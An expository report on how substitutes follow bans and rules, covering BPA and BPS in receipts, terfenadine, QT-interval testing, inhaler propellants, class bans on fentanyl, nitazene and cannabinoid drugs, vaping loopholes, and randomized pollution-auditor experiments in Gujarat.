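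The newest coolants, hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs), hardly warm the climate, but some of them break down into trifluoroacetic acid (TFA), which persists in water. Hart, Hossaini and colleagues (2026), in *Growth in Production and Environmental Deposition of Trifluoroacetic Acid*, found that the long-lived replacements for CFCs produced about 3.5 times as much TFA in 2022 as in 2000, and that HFO-1234yf has recently become an important source too. According to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), TFA can do lasting harm to aquatic life. The Kigali Amendment's accounting leaves TFA out because it measures gases by their warming potential.

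Some foam makers turned to a toxic solvent even though they had a subsidy to adopt a safer substitute. The fund that helps poorer countries comply with the Montreal Protocol had paid for them to switch from CFC-11 to liquid carbon dioxide. Seidel and Ye report that the new process had technical problems, and a large percentage of the firms fell back on methylene chloride, the toxic solvent, which was cheap. The fund then stopped approving such projects until it had reviewed them.

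### Bisphenol A and its relatives

Bisphenol A (BPA) is used in hard clear plastic, in food can linings, and in till receipts as the developer, the chemical that makes print appear when the paper is heated. It also mimics the hormone oestrogen and may damage fertility. In 2014 France proposed an EU limit on BPA in receipts to protect cashiers, who handle them all day. The resulting rule, set out in ECHA's *Annex XVII to REACH*, applies only to BPA and has banned the sale of thermal paper containing 0.02 percent or more of it by weight since 2 January 2020.

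Paper makers mostly replaced BPA with bisphenol S (BPS), a chemical with a very similar structure. ECHA's *The use of bisphenol A and its alternatives in thermal paper* (2020) reports that EU sales of BPA paper fell by 101,000 tonnes in 2019, the last year before the limit, while sales of BPS paper rose by 83,000 tonnes. Sales of paper with any other developer rose by less than 4,000 tonnes. The agency projected 307,000 tonnes of BPS paper for 2022, nearly five times the 2014 figure, but this assumed that three-quarters of the remaining BPA paper would switch to BPS.

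The agency's risk committee had already noted in 2015 that France considered BPS the most likely substitute, according to Chemycal, a news service on chemical rules. *Thermal Reaction* (Konkel, 2013) reported that the US EPA had assessed 19 alternatives for receipts in 2012 and found no clear best choice.

*Bisphenol S and F* (Rochester and Bolden, 2015) covers 32 studies of bisphenol S (BPS) and bisphenol F (BPF), two common substitutes for bisphenol A (BPA). On average, BPS was about a third as strong as BPA at imitating oestrogen, and BPF was about as strong as BPA. The BPF average is only a rough guide, because results ranged from a tenth of BPA's strength to almost five times it. Most of the studies tested cells, so they can't show how much the substitutes harm people.

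Two substitutes for BPA, BPS and BPF, look worse than BPA in animal studies. *EFSA FCM Note for Guidance Update* (Al Harraq, 2025), a European Food Safety Authority presentation, summarises a screening by ECHA. Pregnancy problems, such as fewer embryos implanting, appeared at daily doses of 300 milligrams of BPS per kilogram of body weight and 100 of BPF, but not at BPA doses up to 640. People take in far less than this, so the comparison is evidence that the substitutes share the hazard, but it does not show that handling receipts makes cashiers infertile.

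Switzerland banned both BPA and BPS from receipts in 2020. *Evaluating the efficiency of the 2020 ban of BPA and BPS* (2024) compares Swiss receipts collected before and after the ban. The share with BPA fell from 82.2 percent in 2013–14 to 10.8 percent in 2021, when 60.3 percent used Pergafast 201, a developer that the paper describes as less toxic. But the share with BPS rose from 3.1 to 19.1 percent despite the ban, so about three receipts in ten still contained a banned chemical. Even so, banning BPS along with BPA seems to have moved most of the market to a different kind of chemical.

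The EU has gone further for food packaging. In 2023 its food safety authority cut the tolerable daily intake of BPA by a factor of 20,000, to a level that people of all ages exceeded. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2024/3190* (2024) then banned BPA in most materials that touch food. It exempts some filter membranes, which have no workable alternative, and the coatings of very large tanks. The regulation also defines bisphenols by their structure, as two hydroxyphenyl groups joined by one bridging atom, and bans every bisphenol or derivative that EU law classifies as a serious hazard to genes, reproduction or hormones, or as a cause of cancer. The ban automatically covers any that are classified later, which safefood describes as a first for food-contact rules.

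The ban on BPA in food packaging only partly closes the loophole in the receipt limit. Ingredients Network's *Bisphenol A packaging ban brings challenges* reports that, when adopted, the ban covered just two other bisphenols, one of which was probably not used in food packaging. A packaging maker could still lawfully switch to BPF until officials classified it as hazardous. Firms already using a newly classified bisphenol can also keep using it while the Commission considers their application, if they apply within nine months. Under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2026/250* (2026), the ban took effect for most new single-use packaging on 20 July 2026 and will take effect for cans of fruit, vegetables and fish in January 2028.

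A group restriction on bisphenols that would cover receipts is still pending. Germany proposed one but withdrew it in August 2023, after a public consultation. It now intends to submit a new version by 12 March 2027, according to the European Outdoor Group's *REACH Annex XV*. The plan names five bisphenols and may let the Commission add others later. If it succeeds, more than a decade will have passed since regulators identified BPS as the likely replacement.

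### Terfenadine and fexofenadine

Terfenadine, sold as Seldane, was a popular allergy drug because it didn't make people drowsy. FDA's *Ventricular Arrhythmia (Torsades de Pointes) Occurring in Association with Terfenadine Use* summarises a 1990 case report of a 39-year-old woman who kept fainting while taking terfenadine. She had also been treating herself with ketoconazole, an antifungal drug, and had developed torsades de pointes, a fast and sometimes fatal heart rhythm. Her QT interval, the time the heart's lower chambers take to fire and recover electrically, was 655 milliseconds after correction for heart rate, compared with a normal value of about 400.

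The liver normally converts terfenadine almost completely into fexofenadine, which relieves the allergy. Ketoconazole blocks the conversion, so terfenadine builds up in the blood and slows the heart's electrical recovery after each beat. NEJM Clinician describes an experiment in which six healthy volunteers took terfenadine for a week and then added ketoconazole. All six then had unconverted terfenadine in their blood and longer QT intervals. Four had to stop the ketoconazole within a week.

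Chemists looking for a safer terfenadine had an unusually clear target, because the body already converts the drug into fexofenadine, which lacks its danger. According to Elliott and Chan's *Fexofenadine* (1997), Sepracor developed fexofenadine and sold the rights to Hoechst Marion Roussel, which held the patent on terfenadine. The FDA approved fexofenadine without terfenadine's boxed warning and moved in early 1997 to take terfenadine off the market. There had been hundreds of reports of dangerous heart rhythms and sudden death, but the FDA's stated reason was that the risk was not worth taking now that fexofenadine was available, according to Pharmacist's Letter's *Terfenadine off the market*. The substitute existed before the ban and made it easy to impose.

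Fexofenadine seems to have been a real improvement on terfenadine. In *Cardiovascular safety of fexofenadine HCl*, Pratt, Mason and colleagues found no significant lengthening of the QT interval in heart recordings from volunteers and allergy patients. The main counter-evidence is a Dutch report on a 67-year-old man whose QT interval lengthened on fexofenadine, shortened when he stopped, and lengthened again when he restarted. This suggests that the drug affected him, but a single case among so many users doesn't show a risk comparable to terfenadine's.

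### A test for every new drug

Terfenadine was one of several medicines that companies withdrew around that time because of torsades. This heart rhythm is so rare that a trial of a few thousand patients may not include a single case, so regulators chose a proxy, the drug's effect on the QT interval. ICH's *The Clinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential* (2005), a guideline that regulators in the EU, Japan and the United States agreed with the drug industry, calls for companies to measure this effect for nearly every new drug.

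In the standard study, healthy volunteers take the drug at normal and high doses, a placebo, and another medicine known to lengthen the heart's QT interval slightly. The researchers estimate how much longer the interval is on the drug than on placebo, and calculate a one-sided 95 percent upper confidence limit for that difference. The drug passes if this limit is under 10 milliseconds at every time point. For example, if the average difference is 4 milliseconds with a standard error of 2.5, the upper limit is 4 + 1.645 × 2.5, or about 8.1, and the drug passes. With a standard error of 4, the limit is about 10.6 and the drug fails.

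The threshold has to be small because terfenadine at ordinary doses lengthened the average interval by only about 6 milliseconds, even though the fainting woman's interval reached 655. The design is also hard to game, because a small or careless study widens the margin of error and makes the drug more likely to fail. If the recordings can't detect the effect of the comparison medicine, the study doesn't count.

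Torsades does not appear to have led regulators to withdraw any medicine first approved since 2005. The test is probably part of the reason, but companies had also begun laboratory screening for the effect on heart cells that made terfenadine dangerous, and there is no group of untested new drugs for comparison.

Critics object that the QT interval predicts torsades poorly, so companies drop useful compounds that would have been safe. Verapamil, an old heart drug, blocks the same channel in heart cells as terfenadine, yet it rarely causes torsades because it also blocks another channel, which offsets the effect. A company that found a new compound blocking the first channel today might abandon it before any patient took it. Regulators can still approve a drug that fails the 10-millisecond test. They ask for more heart monitoring in later trials, and in 2006 they approved the angina drug ranolazine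 although it lengthens the interval. But the extra cost and the prospect of a warning label may be enough to end a project. Companies rarely publish what they abandon, so nobody knows how many good medicines the threshold has kept off the market. Regulators have since made the test cheaper by accepting heart recordings from early trials in place of a separate study, but they have kept the 10-millisecond threshold.

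### Asthma inhalers

Inhalers used CFCs to push medicine into the lungs, and the Montreal Protocol allowed this for as long as patients lacked good alternatives. The most common of these medicines was albuterol, which opens the airways during an asthma attack. Wouters, Feldman and Tu trace its US history in *Product Hopping in the Drug Industry*. The original patents expired in 1989, and by 1997 four generic inhalers were available, typically for $15 or less. Meanwhile, companies developed inhalers with hydrofluoroalkane (HFA) propellants, the medical term for HFCs, and the first reached the market in 1996.

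Several inhaler makers then formed a group that lobbied for a ban on the CFC versions. In 2005 the FDA announced that the ban would take effect at the end of 2008. The generics disappeared, and new patents on the propellants and devices kept new ones out until 2020. Annual sales of brand-name albuterol inhalers rose from under $200 million in the early 2000s to more than $1 billion by 2010, and sales from 2007 to 2021 totaled about $15 billion. Some companies said they had spent $250 million to $400 million on development.

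In the insurance records of about 147,000 privately insured people with asthma, patients' average payment per prescription rose from $13.60 in 2004 to $25.00 just after the ban, then fell to $21.00 by the end of 2010. Each extra $10 reduced use by slightly less than one percentage point, and hospital visits for asthma didn't change. The records leave out people without insurance, who faced larger price rises.

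Banning CFC inhalers did little to protect the ozone layer. American inhalers released about 1,200 tonnes of CFCs a year, roughly 0.1 percent of world emissions in 1986. Wouters and colleagues argue that the FDA could have saved patients and insurers billions by waiting for generic HFA inhalers. They are probably right that the treaty allowed the agency to wait. However, companies might have invested less in the new inhalers if they had expected every CFC exemption to last until their own patents ran out.

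The same thing could happen again, because HFA warms the climate and manufacturers are now promoting newly patented, greener inhalers. Wouters and colleagues want the FDA to keep HFA inhalers legal until patients can buy a generic version of a greener alternative. They note that dry-powder inhalers, which need no propellant, already exist.

### Whether the rule named the item or the harm

| Rule | What it named | Main replacement | Problem with the replacement |
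| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Montreal Protocol | Gases that destroy ozone | HCFCs, then HFCs | Warming |
| EU receipt limit | BPA | BPS | Similar hazard |
| Swiss receipt ban | BPA and BPS | Pergafast 201 | Less toxic, on present evidence |
| Terfenadine withdrawal | One drug | Fexofenadine | None of similar size |
| Heart-rhythm guideline | A longer QT interval | Drugs that pass | Good drugs possibly lost |
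| CFC inhaler ban | One type of propellant | HFA inhalers | Higher prices, warming |

Restricting a single named substance worked for terfenadine because doctors knew exactly what caused the harm and the available substitute lacked that property. It worked badly for BPA in receipts because the likely cause was a structure that BPS shares. The heart-rhythm guideline covers the harm itself, or at least a proxy for it, so a company can't get around it by changing the molecule.

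The ozone treaty falls between a ban on named substances and a ban on a harm. It lists individual gases, but governments chose them all for one kind of damage and kept adding to the list. HFCs were therefore a real solution to the ozone problem, but the treaty did not cover their warming effect until 2016. A rule aimed at one harm can stop substitutes from causing that harm again, but it does not protect against other harms, such as TFA in water or higher inhaler prices.

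### Why case histories can't give frequencies

The share of failures among these cases is a poor estimate of how often replacements go wrong, because researchers write case histories about replacements that turned out to be scandals or triumphs. Suppose governments had banned 1,000 products and 100 of the replacements were harmful. If researchers described half of the harmful replacements and 5 percent of the harmless ones, there would be 50 histories of failure and 45 of success. A reader who counted them would conclude that more than half of all replacements were harmful, when only one in ten was.

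Failed replacements can be over-reported, as the bisphenols show. Toxicologists studied BPS and BPF closely because they resemble BPA. Manufacturers also replaced BPA plastics with polypropylene and polyethylene, according to *Tetramethyl Bisphenol F*, a 2025 review, but those switches attract far less attention. Successes can be over-reported too, since governments and companies like to publicise them.

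Whether a replacement looks like a success also depends on when its history is written. An account of HFCs written in 1995 would have been a success story, one written in 2015 would have focused on global warming, and one written in 2040 may be about TFA. To estimate how often replacements go wrong, researchers would have to start from a complete list of restrictions, such as every entry in the EU annex that contains the BPA limit, and follow the replacements for each item over the same number of years.

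## Sales, seizure and laboratory records after drug and nicotine bans

Drug law is close to a repeated experiment in how to draft a ban. Legislators can ban drugs one by one or as a class, and EU regulators of bisphenols and drafters of bans on AI uses face the same choice. According to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime's notice *Announcement to place synthetic cannabinoids under generic control* (2021), China had by then banned well over 100 new drugs by name. China also banned three families of drugs between 2019 and 2025, and laboratories around the world recorded what dealers sold next.

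Unlike carmakers, the people who make these drugs sell many products that exist only because of a ban. A chemist alters an illegal drug just enough to make it legal, then sells the new version until it is banned too.

### How the records work

Forensic laboratories compare the chemical fingerprint of a seized powder with that of a known sample, called a reference standard. According to *Street Drug Analysis* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, scientists usually can't confirm the identity of a new drug without one. New drugs therefore tend to enter the records late. For some months after a ban, the data may show the old drug disappearing but omit the successor already on the street, which makes the ban look more successful than it was.

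The US Drug Enforcement Administration collects results from laboratories that handle more than 98 percent of the country's drug cases. But about 30 percent of what police submit is never analysed, because laboratories have backlogs or the defendant pleads guilty first. Border seizure figures include only what officers find, so a rise can mean more drugs or more searching. Death records measure harm more directly, but coroners decide case by case which tests to order. Sales figures exist only for products that shops sell openly, such as e-cigarettes.

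### Fentanyl and its analogues

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid, 50 to 100 times as potent as morphine, that doctors use for severe pain. Its analogues are drugs with a similar structure. Until 2018 the DEA banned them one at a time, and even an emergency order typically took over a year, during which more analogues appeared. Prosecutors could also use a 1986 law against analogues that were not yet banned, but they had to convince each jury that the drug resembled a banned one in both structure and effect. Different juries sometimes disagreed about the same substance.

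In February 2018 the DEA placed all "fentanyl-related substances" in Schedule I, the category for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. The order covered any substance that differs from fentanyl by one or more of five listed changes to the molecule. Congress extended it ten times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* (2025), and made it permanent in July 2025.

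GAO's *Synthetic Opioids* (2021) compared laboratory reports from 2016 and 2017 with those from 2018 and 2019. Reports of analogues that the law didn't name fell by 89 percent, from 7,058 to 787. However, the second figure excludes 11 analogues that the DEA had banned by name shortly before the class order. These accounted for 5,065 reports in 2018 and 2019. Including them gives 5,852, a fall of only about 17 percent. Reports of all fentanyl analogues and related compounds, including those banned earlier, rose from 28,464 to 43,967.

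GAO did not establish what caused the fall in unlisted analogues. It had only two years of data after the order, and China's controls, drug prices, police priorities and better detection could all have contributed.

The number of new analogues is better evidence that the class ban changed what chemists did. The DEA identified 26 between January 2016 and January 2018, about one a month, but only 12 in the next two and a half years. The later ones also sold less. Laboratories reported one earlier analogue, acryl fentanyl, 2,149 times in 2016 and 2017, more than four times as often as all 12 later ones combined. The theory predicts both declines, because a new analogue no longer gave its maker a year of legal doubt.

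Dealers did not need a new analogue, though, because they could sell ordinary fentanyl. Once the ban removed the legal advantage of analogues, dealers risked little more by switching to a drug that was already illegal. Deaths involving fentanyl rose in 2018 while those involving analogues fell. Federal courts sentenced 895 people for trafficking fentanyl in 2019 and 3,639 in 2024. The class ban seems to have ended much of the avoidance through new analogues, but dealers continued to evade the law by selling fentanyl.

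China banned fentanyl-related substances as a class in May 2019. US border officers made 352 seizures of fentanyl and its analogues arriving from China in the 2018 fiscal year, and 10 in the first ten months of the 2020 fiscal year. Over the same period, seizures from Mexico, where criminal groups were importing the ingredients and making the drug, rose from 220 to 669. The fall in seizures from China began well before the ban took effect, perhaps because manufacturers expected it or because American inspectors had become better at finding parcels. The US Government Accountability Office could not say how much of the shift the Chinese law caused.

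### Nitazenes and orphines

Nitazenes are a different family of opioids from the fentanyls, so neither the American nor the Chinese fentanyl definition covered them. UNODC first recorded isotonitazene, the first modern nitazene, in 2019, the year of China's fentanyl ban. Zhu, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2026) counted 43 nitazene reports from American forensic laboratories for 2019 and 1,905 for 2024, and most of the rise came before 2022.

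The timing fits the idea that nitazenes replaced fentanyl analogues, but nitazene numbers are small compared with those for fentanyl. The DEA thinks nitazenes are unlikely to replace fentanyl because they are harder to make. However, 29 countries reported nitazenes in 2024, compared with 18 that reported fentanyl analogues, according to UNODC's *The threat of nitazenes and orphines*.

Governments first banned nitazenes by name, and the mix of nitazenes changed. Isotonitazene made up 98 percent of American nitazene reports in 2019, but by 2024 metonitazene and protonitazene each accounted for about 30 percent. DEA (2025) reports that suppliers, mainly in China, introduce new nitazenes when bans make the current ones riskier to produce. In July 2024 China listed 46 new drugs, including some nitazenes. According to China Daily's *China clamps down on nitazene-related substances* (2025), officials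 then found people using substitutes and banned the whole family from 1 July 2025. Britain had banned the family that January. The United States continued to ban nitazenes by name, and DEA gave notice of seven more in June 2025.

The next replacement was orphines, a third group of opioids that neither fentanyl nor nitazene test strips detect. The Center for Forensic Science Research and Education (CFSRE), an American laboratory, found that the share of samples containing nitazenes declined after China's ban while the share containing orphines rose. Most of the rise came from cychlorphine, which is about ten times as potent as fentanyl in laboratory tests. CFSRE (2026) found it in the blood of 25 people who had died of overdoses, and it was the only opioid in 11 of them. By May 2026, UNODC (2026) had counted 182 seizures and 78 deaths in reports from around the world.

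CFSRE first detected cychlorphine in mid-2024, a year before China's class ban, so the ban can't have prompted its invention. The ban may have made cychlorphine more attractive to sellers, or they may already have been preparing for tighter control of nitazenes.

The decline in nitazenes was also uneven. At one American site, the share of drug samples testing positive rose from about 5 percent in May and June to 12 percent (18 of 146) in November and December 2025, according to the National Drug Early Warning System (NDEWS, 2026). Most of the 18 positives came from test strips, however, and some strips react to caffeine, which dealers often mix into heroin, according to UNODC's *Increasing nitazene and orphine analogues (synthetic opioids)* (2026). Dealers may also have been selling old stock.

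Governments have again started by banning individual compounds by name. Several countries controlled an earlier orphine, brorphine, soon after its discovery in 2019. CFSRE's *Emerging Global Synthetic Opioid Threats* (2026) suggests that these controls sped up the appearance of variants. But the variants appeared about four years later, which weakens the link, and the pressure on nitazenes is at least as likely a cause. In July 2026 the DEA moved to ban four orphines by name. NDEWS's *Weekly Briefing Issue 292* (2026) reported this alongside a New York State alert about a fifth orphine.

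### Synthetic cannabinoids

Synthetic cannabinoids act on the same brain receptors as cannabis, often more strongly. In 2021, Chinese officials knew of 297 varieties worldwide and had found 103 in China (Zhang 2021, *Nation to become first to control entire class of synthetic cannabis*). That May they announced a ban on the whole class, effective 1 July. The ban defined the class by seven core structures. A core structure is the central part of a molecule, to which chemists attach the rest.

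Compounds with other cores spread within months. East and South-East Asian countries reported seven synthetic cannabinoids for the first time in 2021. Four were OXIZIDs, a group whose core was apparently not among the seven banned cores. UNODC's *New generation of synthetic cannabinoid receptor agonists circumventing legal controls* (2022) concluded that chemists had probably developed them to get around the ban. *Synthetic Cannabinoids in the United States* (Krotulski, Walton and colleagues, 2022) reported a similar shift away from the banned structures in American samples.

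Hair samples from New York nightclub visitors weaken this explanation. Hair grows about a centimetre a month, so a six-centimetre strand holds traces of roughly six months of drug use. *Five cases of unintentional exposure to BZO-4en-POXIZID among nightclub attendees* describes five young women whose hair contained this OXIZID. Researchers collected three samples on 20 June 2021, before China's ban took effect, and two on 16 July. Four samples were long enough to divide into two six-month segments, and three of those four women showed repeated exposure. The results therefore place some of the exposure about half a year before the ban, before China had announced it.

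None of the women tested positive for THC, the main active ingredient of cannabis, and they had probably taken the OXIZID unknowingly in another drug. Five people are too few to show how common the drug was, and hair gives only rough dates. But the drug was already on sale in New York, so the published text of the ban can't be why someone made it, though the ban could still be why it spread.

Something similar happened in Germany. The country's class law of November 2016 covered three kinds of core, and cannabinoids with a different core reached the market two weeks after it took effect, according to *"Spice"-related deaths in and around Munich, Germany*. Two weeks is too short to design, make and ship new drugs, so manufacturers had presumably prepared these while the law was still being debated. The Munich researchers still found fewer deaths involving synthetic cannabinoids after 2016,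 even though they were testing more bodies.

A class ban seems to push sellers towards substitutes that chemists already have, as the Montreal Protocol revived interest in molecules known since the 1930s. The substitute may be safer or more dangerous, largely by chance. In *Pharmacological evaluation of new generation OXIZID synthetic cannabinoid receptor agonists*, Patel, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested five OXIZIDs on cells and mice and found them weaker than earlier synthetic cannabinoids. Cychlorphine, by contrast, is stronger than most of the drugs it replaced.

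### Bans where the drugs are made

*Legislating novel psychoactive substances* (Rock, Treble and Copeland, 2026) compared the dates of British, Chinese and UN bans with the drugs that coroners in England, Wales and Northern Ireland found in people who died between 2007 and 2022. Britain imports nearly all its new psychoactive drugs, mostly from China. Detections generally followed the dates of Chinese bans more closely than those of British bans.

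Britain's 2016 ban, one of the broadest anywhere, prohibits selling any psychoactive substance that the law doesn't exempt. It ended open sales in shops, but Rock and colleagues counted 87 detections of synthetic cannabinoids in 2018, up from 18 in 2015. After China's class ban, detections of the compounds it newly covered fell from 100 in 2021 to 10 in 2022. Only three detections in 2022 involved cannabinoids outside the Chinese definition. Detections of ordinary cannabis were almost unchanged, at 511 and 512, so missing records don't explain the fall. But laboratories may have overlooked some newer compounds.

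The pattern was similar for the stimulant mephedrone. Britain banned it in 2010, but coroners still found it in 25 to 34 deaths a year from 2011 to 2015. China banned it in 2015, and the number of such deaths in Britain fell to 7 the next year.

Rock and colleagues ran no statistical tests, because the British, Chinese and UN measures came too close together to separate their effects. Some of the declines may also reflect the loss of a single supplier. Coroners found carfentanil, an extremely potent fentanyl analogue, in 51 deaths in 2017 and in none afterwards. China banned it in 2017, but such a sharp cluster could have ended because one dealer lost his stock.

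Deaths did not fall when there were fewer new drugs. Cocaine detections rose from 502 in 2015 to 1,779 in 2022. Rock and colleagues warn that controls on new drugs may be driving people towards more harmful ones, although cocaine use could have grown for other reasons.

### Flavoured and synthetic nicotine

E-cigarettes show the same problem in a legal market, where shops record sales. In January 2020 the FDA announced that it would act against cartridges, the replaceable pods that fit a reusable device, in any flavour except tobacco and menthol, to make vaping less attractive to teenagers. The policy gave lower priority to disposable devices, which came in the same fruit and sweet flavours.

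The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention analysed retail e-cigarette sales from January 2020 to December 2022. Total sales rose from 15.5 million to 22.7 million units every four weeks. Disposable sales tripled from about 3.8 million to 11.8 million units, raising their share of the total from 25 to 52 percent. Cartridge sales fell only from about 11.7 million to 10.9 million units, though their share dropped from 75 to 48 percent. These figures leave out vape shops and online sales, and they can't show how much disposable sales would have grown without the policy.

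The policy may still have helped for a time. In the government's annual school survey, the share of high-school students who vaped fell from 27.5 percent in 2019 to 19.6 percent in 2020, though Congress had raised the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21 in December 2019. Over the same period, the share of these vapers who used disposables rose from 2.4 to 26.5 percent.

The second gap was that the legal definition of a tobacco product covered only products made or derived from tobacco. In July 2020 the FDA ordered the popular disposable brand Puff Bar off the market. It returned in early 2021 with nicotine that its makers described as synthetic, which left the FDA's authority over it in doubt. Congress extended the definition to nicotine from any source in March 2022. At the end of that year disposables still made up more than half of retail sales, although the FDA had authorised hardly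 any of them. The problem was now enforcement rather than a legal loophole. Some makers have since started using 6-methylnicotine, a close chemical relative that they argue is not nicotine.

### What a broad class costs

A structural definition covers drugs that nobody has made or tested. The fentanyl class includes thousands of substances, and some may be harmless or useful. Government scientists had evaluated 15 of them by March 2021 and found that all 15 had a high potential for abuse. But dealers had chosen to sell those drugs, so they are a poor guide to the rest. The DEA had listed by name 31 fentanyl analogues that would otherwise have fallen within the class, and five of them had medical uses. One of the five, the surgical painkiller remifentanil, would have started in Schedule I if chemists had discovered it after 2018.

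Researchers may still study Schedule I drugs, and the DEA approved all 28 who applied to work on the fentanyl class. Half of the complete applications took 56 days or less, though one took 216. Researchers also need permission from their state and their university, and the whole process can take more than a year. Small institutions often lack the staff to manage the process, and some scientists told GAO that students and junior researchers choose other subjects. The approval rate doesn't reflect this effect because it leaves out everyone who never applied. The resulting lack of research also makes it harder to collect the evidence needed to remove a harmless drug from Schedule I.

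The 2025 HALT Fentanyl Act tries to reduce the burden on researchers. Scientists with federal funding or permission for a clinical trial can use a shorter procedure, and those already registered can begin within 30 days of notifying the DEA. Researchers can continue working on a drug after the government bans it if they apply within 90 days. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025), the law provides no fast way to lift the ban on a drug that turns out to pose little risk.

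Under the class rule, prosecutors no longer have to prove that a fentanyl-related substance acts like fentanyl, so a court could convict someone for selling a drug with no effect. Civil rights groups told GAO that mandatory minimum sentences make this worse. By December 2020, however, prosecutors had brought only eight cases under the rule.

Congress could instead define the class by what a drug does. A 2019 bill would have banned substances that activate the main opioid receptor, which would have covered nitazenes and orphines as soon as anyone made them. Health officials told GAO that adding a drug's effect to the definition would ban fewer harmless substances. The DEA preferred a definition based on structure alone, because chemists can check a drug's structure directly, while its effects are unknown until someone tests it. For synthetic cannabinoids, Congress combined the two approaches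 in 2012, requiring both a listed structure and activity at the cannabis receptor. This protects harmless compounds, but drugs with a new core structure still fall outside the ban.

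## Field and laboratory experiments on rules and auditors

A government's drug ban applies to every dealer on the same day, so researchers can't observe dealers who still face the old law. In an experiment, researchers can change a rule, or how officials enforce it, for some firms and not for others.

The way firms are selected for audits can bias a study's results. Suppose a regulator offers stricter audits to any factory that volunteers. Careful managers sign up, and their factories then pollute less than the rest, but they would probably have polluted less anyway. Officials' choices can also cause bias. Hanna and Oliva (2010), in *The Impact of Inspections on Air Emissions*, found that American plants cut their air emissions by an average of 15 percent after an inspection, but officials had decided which plants to inspect and when. If they tend to visit after an unusually dirty year, emissions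 might have fallen back without the visit.

If a coin toss decides which factories get the new system, the two groups will have roughly the same mix of careful and careless managers. Any later difference between the groups that is too large to be chance must then come from the new system.

### Factory auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to file an environmental audit every year. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and the boiler smoke, and reports to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor.

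The regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false readings, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories could still shop around for a lenient auditor. They paid about $480 on average for an audit, while proper sampling at a textile plant cost about $800, so some auditors were evidently skipping samples.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help at 473 factories, most of them in textiles, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 at random for the new system, and the other 240 kept the old one. Each treated factory had to use an auditor whom the researchers picked at random and paid a flat fee of about $900 from a common fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random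 fifth of the auditors' measurements, typically about ten days later. In the second year the fee depended on accuracy, ranging from $700 for auditors whose readings were furthest from the rechecks to $1,050 for the most accurate half.

The legal limit for particles in boiler smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. This table gives the share of readings that fell just under it, between 75 and 100 percent of the limit:

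| | Auditors' readings | Independent rechecks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported only 7 percent of factories above the limit, but rechecks found 59 percent above it. A chart of the auditors' readings alone would have looked like the chart of Japanese car weights, and factories cleaning up just enough to pass could have explained it. The rechecks rule this out because the true readings were spread widely on both sides of the limit.

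Across all air and water pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as compliant. The new system cut that share by about 80 percent. Auditors in the new system still reported far more readings just under the particle limit than the rechecks found, so their reporting was not fully honest.

Several audit firms worked in both groups at the same time, and they reported more pollution at treated factories than at the others. The improvement therefore didn't come from better auditors choosing to join the new system, and most of the dishonesty came from the old arrangement rather than from a few crooked firms.

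### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the factories. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary between factories) lower at treated factories than at the others. Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

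Yet the share of readings within the legal limits was 57 percent at control factories and only about 3 percentage points higher at treated ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The dirtiest factories had made nearly all the cuts, and they were so far over the limits that a large cut still left them in breach. For biochemical oxygen demand, a standard measure of organic waste in water, the limit was 30 milligrams per litre, but the average in the rechecks was 191 at factories whose waste water got no further treatment. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations would be about 43 milligrams per litre.

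The regulator's penalties explain why the dirtiest factories reacted most. When its own inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10 percent of cases. For readings more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70 percent. Although the law set a single limit, in practice penalties tended to rise with the size of the violation, and factories responded to that. The reform reduced pollution without improving legal compliance, which is the reverse of gaming, so a researcher who looked only at compliance would have concluded that it did nothing for the environment.

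The pollution result is less secure than the result on reporting. Part of it comes from a few untreated factories with extremely high readings, and when Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme values, the estimated fall in pollution shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They thought the high readings were genuine because those factories had a record of violations. About three factories in ten filed no audit report in a given year, but the pollution survey covered them too. This matters because the dirtiest factories seem to have been the most likely not to file under the old system.

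The experiment tested the reforms as a package, so it can't show which of them caused the effects. The treated auditors' pollution readings jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The researchers doubt that higher fees would have achieved much without rechecks, since an auditor could simply have kept the extra money. They put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per factory and the benefit at about $7,300, but they call these figures tentative, and their estimate of factories' cleanup spending includes only equipment.

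### More inspections, chosen at random

The same researchers ran another experiment in Gujarat in the same years, this time on inspections by the regulator's own staff. According to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network that organised the fieldwork, 481 of 960 polluting factories got extra inspections. Each of the 481 was due one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66 percent chance of another in each later quarter. That came to about three a year, more than twice as many as the other factories got.

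In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) report that extra inspections raised compliance only slightly, which they attribute to poor targeting. When the regulator chose where to inspect, it focused on the factories it expected to be dirtiest. Those might get ten inspections a year, while half of all factories got less than one. The extra inspections went to randomly chosen factories, so they mostly reached places with no violations, or with violations too small for the regulator to punish severely.

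Duflo and colleagues modeled the regulator's choices and simulated alternatives to estimate the value of targeting inspections. In the simulation, inspections that the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This figure depends on the model, whereas the experiment directly measured the small effect of the extra visits. They also found that the regulator had poor information about which factories polluted most, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Honest audits could supply some of that information, so the two reforms complement each other.

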